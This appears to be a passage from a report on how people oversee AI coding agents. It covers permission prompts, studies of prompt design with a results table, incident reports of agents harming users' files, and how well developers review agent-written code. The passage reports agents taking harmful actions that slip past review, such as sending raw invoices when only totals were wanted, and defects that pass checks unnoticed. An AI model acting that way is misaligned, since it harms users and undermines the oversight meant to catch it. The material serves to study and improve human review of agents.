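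Reducing fatigue by showing fewer prompts may not be enough to improve decisions. Yan tested this with another group, who first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment.

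Another possible cause is that the prompt lacks the information needed to judge the action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, but the file contains the raw invoices. The user can't tell this from the prompt, however long she studies it, much as the debt-collection lawyer couldn't tell from his two monitors whether his client owned the debt.

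Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
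| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests. But the slowest group did not make the best decisions. If the difference in decisions between the last two versions is real, ranking them by review time alone would put them in the wrong order. With only 20 people per version, Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance.

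Better prompts also have drawbacks. At the study's rates, replacing the short description with the best version would catch about 1.5 more of the five harmful actions in 1,000 prompts, but the user would also refuse about 59 more harmless ones. If each prompt took 17 seconds longer, reviewing all 1,000 would take nearly five more hours. The extra refusals and time give people a reason to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

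*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports had both problems). A log of the user's own approvals would therefore not have recorded most of these failures. The reports can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

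### Review time for AI-written code

Developers can also check the code after the agent has written it. In 44 screen-recorded tasks analysed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line. The developers were experienced, and their tools are now well out of date. A better agent might need less correction but also produce more code to read in the same hour, so the 9% is a poor guide to current practice. In the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate.

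More recent data cover time to merge, which is how long a proposed change waits before someone adds it to the shared code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects generally merged agents' changes faster than people's, although the overall difference was negligible. The agents' changes were also shorter on average, which could explain a faster review. Time to merge is only a loose upper limit on review time, because a change may wait days before anyone opens it.

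More time spent looking at code doesn't guarantee a better review. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily identified faulty code when a visible failure drew attention to it, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and felt highly confident. Some had run only generic checks and others had misinterpreted evidence of the defect, so a log would have shown activity in both cases.

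Careful code review also doesn't make up for careless approval of actions, because a developer who reads all of the finished code could already have approved a command that exposed customer data. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference.
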